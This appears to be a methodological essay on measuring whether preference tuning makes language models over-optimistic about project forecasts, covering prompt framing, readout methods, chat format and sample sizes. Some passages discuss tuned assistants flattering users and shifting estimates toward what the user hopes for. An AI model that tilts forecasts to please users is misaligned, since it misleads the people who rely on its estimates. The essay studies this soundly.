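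Suppose a researcher asks a base model for the chance that each of many online shops will open on time. Only 60% of the replies contain a usable number, and those numbers average 55. If the other replies would have averaged 45, the correct figure is

$$0.6\times 55+0.4\times 45=51$$

The base model's reported average is 4 points too high. The tuned model almost always gives a number, so this error affects only the base model's average. If the tuned model's estimates also average 51, the two models agree, but the tuned model will look 4 points less optimistic.

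The missing estimates are unknown, so the true average could be anywhere from 33, if they were all 0, to 73, if they were all 100. That is a range of 40 points. For the base model in *OptimismBench* that gave usable answers only 11% of the time, the same calculation gives a range of about 89 points.

Filling the gaps with the average of the usable answers doesn't help, because the overall average is still 55. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) filled gaps this way in tuned models' written percentages. This did little harm, since fewer than 2% of the answers were missing with any of the ten prompts.

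A better remedy is to end the prompt where only a number makes sense, for example after "Estimated chance of opening on time, in percent:". The researcher can then read the probabilities of the possible numbers from the output layer and report how much probability went to anything else. Comparing the checkpoints only on projects for which both gave an answer also helps. This removes the error if the base model fails to answer mostly on risky projects, but not if hopeful replies about the same project are more likely to contain a number than gloomy ones.

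Even a usable number may not be an attempt at the right answer. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, points out that good textbooks contain deliberate mistakes. It gives examples from the training data of an open model, including an explanation of a common error in applying supply and demand. A base model prompted with "Question" and "Answer" may therefore continue with a wrong answer and an explanation of why it is wrong. Similarly, a model's estimate of "six weeks" could be the start of a lesson on unrealistic schedules.

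Chan and colleagues conclude that researchers can't treat a base model's errors as failed attempts to be correct. An assistant's errors are different because its instruction data pair every request with a successful reply. This is less of a problem for short factual questions, where Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated after five worked examples. The models' confidence would not have matched their accuracy so closely if they had often been imitating deliberate mistakes. Nobody has made a similar check for project plans, but a researcher could test whether a base model gives longer estimates for finished projects that took longer.

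### The author that the prompt implies

A base model's estimate also depends on who seems to be writing. For example, its estimate for building a clothing store's online shop might be 4 weeks when it continues a web developer's sales pitch, 6 in the owner's plan, 9 in a forum reply from another shopkeeper, and 12 in a post-mortem of the project. If the preference-tuned model estimates 7 weeks, it is more optimistic than the base model in two of the documents and less optimistic in the other two, so a researcher could get either result by choosing the document.

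None of the four is neutral. Even the post-mortem may be too pessimistic, because people tend to write post-mortems about projects that went wrong. A register that lists every project with its start and finish dates would be better, if the prompt can imitate one.

To get comparable estimates, researchers can fix several framings in advance, give all of them to both checkpoints, and compare the checkpoints within each framing. The tuned model can also continue a plain-text document, so it doesn't have to answer as an assistant. Adding a transcript in which a careful consultant answers a client would test whether tuning has mainly changed who the model writes as by default. If it has, the base model's estimates should match the tuned model's in that framing but not in the others.

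The facts have to stay the same across framings, but they can easily change by accident because a sales pitch tends to mention the owner's strengths, while a post-mortem tends to mention her mistakes. In Cho and Koshiyama's tests, adding one sentence of good or bad news moved estimates by 7 to 15 points, so a stray remark about the owner's experience could outweigh a modest effect of tuning.

### Numbers in the worked examples

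Researchers often put a few worked examples at the start of a prompt to show a base model what an answer looks like. This is fairly safe for trivia, since an example giving the capital of France doesn't help the model guess the capital of Peru. But if five example projects have chances of success averaging 70%, a number near 70% is a plausible continuation for the sixth. The prompt that Zollo and colleagues chose for written percentages includes four sample scores, from 0.18 to 0.99, and an instruction not to reuse them, which a base model may not follow.

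A simple way to describe the effect is to treat each answer as a weighted average of the model's own estimate $e$ and the average $a$ of the examples:

$$\hat p=(1-w)\,e+w\,a$$

Suppose both checkpoints would give a project 50% without any examples, but $w$ is 0.4 for the base model and 0.1 for the assistant. With examples averaging 70%, the base model answers 58% and the assistant 52%. Tuning appears to have reduced optimism by 6 points, even though it only made the model copy the examples less.

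The researcher can detect this pull by running the test twice, once with high examples and once with low ones. When the examples average 30% instead of 70%, the base model answers 42% instead of 58%. Its answer moves 16 points while the examples move 40, so $w$ is 0.4. The midpoint of the two answers is the original 50%, but only because the two sets of examples also average 50%. For other estimates, the researcher would have to solve the formula for $e$. This assumes that the pull is the same at every level.

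Examples can bias a model's estimates even when they contain no numbers. If four out of five example shops opened on time, the examples imply a rate of 80%. For the same reason, example schedules should include both short and long projects, and the researcher should vary the projects' average length.

### Readings that disagree

Token probabilities, verbal estimates and sampled estimates can differ even within one checkpoint. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured several kinds of confidence on questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. It used six matched pairs of models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

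For the first row of the table, the researchers read the probabilities of the four answer letters. For the other rows, they showed the model each option in turn and asked whether it was correct. They recorded the probability of the word "true", a written percentage, or a choice from seven labels running from "very low" to "very high". The figures are calibration errors averaged over the six models.

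| Reading | Base model, plain text | Tuned model, plain text | Tuned model, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Written percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Verbal label | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The base models have smaller errors in every row, but tuning affects the error less than whether the estimates are read from answer letters or written percentages. A base model's written percentages have a larger error than a tuned model's answer letters. Comparing the base models' letters with the tuned models' written percentages would give a gap of 55 points. Using the same method for both gives a gap of 16 points for letters and 22 for percentages.

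The large errors for written percentages come partly from the study's design. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that wrote 65% for every option would have an error of 0.40, almost exactly the average for the base models. The base models' percentages may contain little information about which option is right.

Results from individual training stages show that the way an estimate is read from a model can even reverse the apparent effect of preference tuning. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured three checkpoints of Olmo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on TriviaQA's trivia questions.

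| Reading | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Written confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

DPO made calibration worse when measured by token probabilities, but better when measured by written confidence or by sampling. Tan and colleagues attribute the unstable results for written confidence to differences in how well the checkpoints follow instructions. This is plausible, because a model that fails to follow a request for a percentage will write poor percentages however much it has learned about the subject. The sampling estimate is only a rough probability, because the researchers produced it by rescaling a measure of disagreement to run from 0 to 1.

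The remedy is to take every type of reading from every checkpoint and compare only readings of the same type. For schedules, sampled estimates are probably the best main measure. If different types of reading give different directions for a shift, the researcher should report the discrepancy instead of choosing one result.

### What the chat format adds

Most people use a tuned model through a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's messages from the model's. A base model usually gets plain text, so the two models being compared differ in format as well as training.

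Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effects of tuning and the chat format by also giving the tuned models plain text. When the researchers read answer letters, tuning raised the calibration error by 13.1 points and the chat format added 2.7. For the other readings, the format added 2 to 6 points on average, although it reduced the error for some models.

The format had a larger effect in a second experiment, which tested whether a model is more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. The researchers showed each model a question and an answer, either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how confident it was.

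| Reading | Extra confidence in the model's "own" answer, average of six models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 16 points | 8 points |
| Written percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| Verbal label | 27 points | 22 points |

The paper's headline figure, up to 26% more confidence, corresponds to the average for verbal labels. The difference was larger for some individual models, such as Qwen3 30B, at 46 points.

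The researchers placed all four options in the model's turn one after another, so three of every four were wrong, and the answers shown as the model's weren't necessarily ones it would have chosen. The models were more confident in these answers because they appeared in the model's turn. For written percentages, the wording also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so position may not explain all of that difference.

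Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend reducing this bias by moving the answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence estimate. This improved calibration considerably on the multiple-choice test, but anything that lowered the model's confidence would have helped there. When the answers appeared as the model's own, its confidence in the four options of a question added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the reading. Presenting them as the user's reduced the total to between 135% and 243%, still above the 100% it should be. The same pattern appeared on mathematics problems and on factual questions without listed options.

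The owner of the clothing store could easily run into this bias if she asks an assistant for a plan and then asks, in the same conversation, how likely the plan is to work. If the study's result carries over to plans, she will get a higher estimate than if she had pasted the plan into a new conversation. This is a guess, because the study covered only questions with definite answers.

If the prompt presents the plan as the user's own, the assistant may flatter her. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues argue that flattery can't be the main influence in their data, since it would have raised confidence in the user's answers. But their user showed no attachment to the answer, whereas people usually care about their own plans. When comparing checkpoints, it is safer to attribute the plan to a third person in every prompt. Where possible, researchers should also test both checkpoints with both formats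 to measure how the format affects each.

### Sensitivity to wording

Tuned models may also react more strongly to how a question is phrased. *Mapping from Meaning* tested this with the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, drawing twelve answers to each question. In one condition all twelve came from a single wording, and in another, two came from each of six paraphrases. The table shows how well the spread of the answers separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

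| Questions and model | One wording | Six paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, base | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| TriviaQA, chat | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Natural Questions, base | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Natural Questions, chat | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Paraphrasing helped the chat model and did almost nothing for the base model. The paper calls this score calibration, but it measures only ranking.

A second measure is the share of the variation in answers that comes from changing the wording. With two paraphrases, this was 38% for the chat model and 34% for the base model on TriviaQA, and 32% and 26% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. A model unaffected by wording would still show about 17% by chance. The chat model was more sensitive in every comparison, but with six paraphrases the difference shrank to about one percentage point. These results come from a single pair of small models from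 2023, so newer assistants may behave differently.

A model's sensitivity to wording can produce a false result about optimism. Researchers usually put every project into the same template, so if that template happens to draw hopeful answers from the tuned model, adding more projects will not average the effect away.

Suppose changing the template typically moves the tuned model's average estimate by 8 points and the base model's by 3, independently of each other. With one template, the difference between the checkpoints has a standard deviation from wording alone of

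$$\sqrt{8^2+3^2}\approx 8.5\ \text{points}$$

A real shift of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from this. Using ten templates would reduce the figure to 2.7 points. Some templates should be worded in terms of success and others in terms of failure, so that over-claiming isn't mistaken for optimism.

### Base models that have already seen instructions

All these remedies assume that the base model has had no assistant training, which is increasingly doubtful. The developers of Olmo 3 included instruction data before post-training, and other developers may have done so without documenting it. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a comparison of human and machine writing, says that training on other models' outputs can't be ruled out for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. It treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of such outputs.

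Lambert describes a related problem with the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models, which may have seen questions very close to those in mathematics benchmarks. Models that have seen such questions can improve on a benchmark even when reinforcement learning rewards them at random, which shouldn't happen if the training is teaching them something new. He calls this a substantial source of confusion in early studies of reinforcement learning on those Qwen models. Lambert is writing about leaked test questions, not chatbot prose, but his example shows how hard it is to know what a checkpoint learned during a particular stage when its pretraining data are secret.

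Exposure to assistants' replies during pretraining would usually shrink the measured difference between the base and tuned models. If preference tuning adds 10 points of optimism and the base model has already picked up half of that from chatbot text, the comparison will show only 5. A clear difference would still be evidence that later training added optimism, but a difference near zero wouldn't show that preference tuning has no effect. A model with public training data helps because researchers can search the data for assistants' plans.

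The tuned model poses a similar problem, because comparing a base model with a finished assistant combines the effects of every training stage between them.

Such a comparison can miss whether a model's explanations help readers notice its mistakes. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Justified or Just Convincing?* at four training stages of two open models, Tülu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, using other language models as the readers. One score covered wrong answers that a reader had accepted when shown the answer alone. In grade-school mathematics problems, readers caught 72% of these errors with explanations from the instruction-tuned Tülu model and 60% with explanations from the DPO version.

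The overall score on those problems rose with instruction tuning and fell after DPO, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have partly hidden the fall. The study measured how convincing the explanations were, not how optimistic, but optimism could also rise and fall between stages.

### Having the base model score the assistant's answer

If a base model won't answer reliably, it can still judge an answer that someone else has written. This is the idea behind *BaseCal*. The assistant answers a question in the normal way. The researcher then gives the question and the answer to the base model, which doesn't write anything, and reads the probability it assigns to each token of the answer. The confidence is the average:

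$$c=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}P_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the assistant's answer. The method uses no correct answers for training. The base model never has to produce a reply, so the method also avoids the missing replies described above.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B with five sets of factual questions. The average calibration error was 0.37 with the assistants' own token probabilities and 0.16 with the method, which was 43% lower than with the best competing methods that don't need correct answers. On TriviaQA, the Llama model's error fell from 0.17 to 0.03. The method worked less well on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where the same model's error was still 0.30, down from 0.53. Temperature repair, which does need correct answers,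 reached 0.09 there.

Running a second model takes time, so the researchers also trained a small add-on that converts the assistant's internal state into an estimate of the base model's. A single linear layer was enough to reduce the average error to 0.19. Tuning therefore seems to leave much of the information about uncertainty inside the model, even when the model's probabilities no longer reflect it.

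For plans, the averaging is a serious weakness. If the base model gives the word "six" in "The online shop will open in six weeks" a probability of 0.2 and each of the other seven tokens 0.9, the average is 0.81. Replacing "six" with a word that has a probability of 0.1 lowers the average only to 0.80. The score depends almost entirely on the words around the estimate, but the shop's owner wants to know about the number.

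Long answers are a further problem. Tan and colleagues say they haven't tested long texts or complex reasoning, and Zollo and colleagues got poor results when they scored reasoning models' answers this way. In five Qwen3 pairs, the base model's probabilities for the whole response scored 0.34 to 0.43 at separating right from wrong answers, which is worse than chance. Its probabilities for the final answer alone scored 0.46 to 0.51, while agreement among 100 sampled answers from the tuned model scored 0.81 to 0.85. Zollo and colleagues suggest that long chains of reasoning look so unlike the base model's training text that its probabilities stop being informative. A careful project plan might have the same effect.

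The method also measures how likely a base model is to write a statement, so any optimism from the training text will remain in the supposedly corrected confidence. The researcher needs access to both sets of weights, which rules out most commercial assistants.

Scoring prepared text is still useful for comparing checkpoints, with some changes. A researcher could give every checkpoint the same project description followed by two possible endings, "the shop opened on time" and "the shop opened late", and compute

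$$\hat p=\frac{P(\text{on time})}{P(\text{on time})+P(\text{late})}$$

Each term is the probability of the whole ending. No checkpoint has to follow an instruction, and predictable words shared by both endings mostly cancel out.

A model may give one ending a higher probability because its wording is more common, whatever the project. A standard correction would subtract the difference in probability that remains when the prompt describes no project, but that could also remove a general lean towards good outcomes, which the researcher wants to measure. Using many pairs of endings is better, with the good outcome in the more common phrase in some pairs and in the rarer one in others.

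### Designing a fair comparison

A comparison that deals with these problems would use a model with saved checkpoints, such as the Tülu 3 series. Comparing each checkpoint with the one before it would show which training stage changed the estimates. Repeating the test on an Olmo model would help, since its training data are public.

The DPO stage changes both the training objective and the training text. A control copy could train on only the preferred replies, with the ordinary next-token loss. If it became as optimistic as the DPO version, the content of those replies would be responsible, rather than the comparison between better and worse ones.

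The projects should finish after the latest date in any of the training data, including post-training data. The researcher should choose projects as they begin and follow all of them, because a search for finished projects would miss the abandoned ones. For a question such as "Will the shop open by 1 March?", an abandoned shop counts as a no. For a question about duration, the time elapsed on an unfinished project is only a minimum, and the analysis has to treat it as one.

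Every checkpoint would receive each project in several framings with identical facts, and would answer questions about both success and failure. The main results would be the signed error for probabilities and the log error for durations, reported alongside calibration errors.

Some prompts should also state which answer the user hopes for. Cho and Koshiyama did not do this in their test for sycophancy. One user could hope that the shop opens on time and another that it opens late, perhaps because he has bet on it. Both users should be outsiders, since an owner's hopes might be evidence of how hard she will work. For a base model, the same information can appear in a letter that the document answers.

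Let $f_+$ be the estimated chance of opening on time when the user hopes for it, $f_-$ the estimate when the user hopes for a delay, and $q$ the share of shops that do open on time. Then

$$\text{effect of the user's hopes}=\frac{f_+-f_-}{2},\qquad \text{remaining optimism}=\frac{f_++f_-}{2}-q$$

Suppose the instruction-tuned model estimates 52% when the user hopes for the outcome and 48% when the user hopes against it, while the DPO version estimates 65% and 45%. The effect of the user's hopes, measured as half the gap between the two estimates, has grown from 2 points to 10, and the average estimate has risen from 50% to 55%. DPO has therefore added 8 points of sycophancy and 5 points of optimism that doesn't depend on what the user wants.

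The table shows what each of the three views predicts.

| Measurement | Preference tuning causes the optimism | The optimism comes from pretraining | The effect depends on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's signed error | Near zero | Positive, at least in documents written like plans | No fixed prediction |
| Change after instruction tuning | Small | Small | Depends on the example replies |
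| Change after preference tuning | Clearly positive | Small | Positive if raters prefer hopeful replies, otherwise zero or negative |
| Effect of framing on the base model | Small | Large, with plans more hopeful than records of finished projects | No fixed prediction |
| Effect of the user's hopes | Grows with preference tuning | About the same before and after | Grows only if raters reward agreement |

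The last view is hard to refute with existing checkpoints because it allows a shift in either direction. To test it, a researcher would need to train two copies of the instruction-tuned model further, one on ordinary human preferences and the other with a Brier penalty on forecasts of finished projects. If the second copy's forecasts for new projects were no more realistic than the first's, the case for outcome-based training would be much weaker.

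### How many projects the comparison needs

Both checkpoints estimate the same projects, so the researcher can subtract one estimate from the other for each project and average the differences. If these differences have a standard deviation of $s$ and the true average shift is $d$, the required number of projects is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it exists. Detecting a shift of 5 points with a standard deviation of 20 takes about 126 projects, compared with the 60 scenarios in *OptimismBench*. A shift of 2.5 points would need about 500. Testing three training stages for the 5-point shift, with a correction for the extra comparisons, would need about 170.

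These numbers hold only if the projects are independent and the researcher has already averaged over enough templates and framings. A hundred online shops opened by clients of the same web developer would provide much less information than a hundred unrelated projects, and adding more projects can't correct a misleading prompt.

Testing whether either checkpoint's forecasts are realistic takes many more projects than comparing the two checkpoints. Each outcome is yes or no, so the error of a single forecast can have a standard deviation of nearly 50 points even when the forecasts are right on average. Detecting a 5-point signed error would then take about 785 finished projects. With 126 projects, a researcher could establish that the assistant's forecasts are 5 points more optimistic than the base model's, but not which model's forecasts are more realistic.
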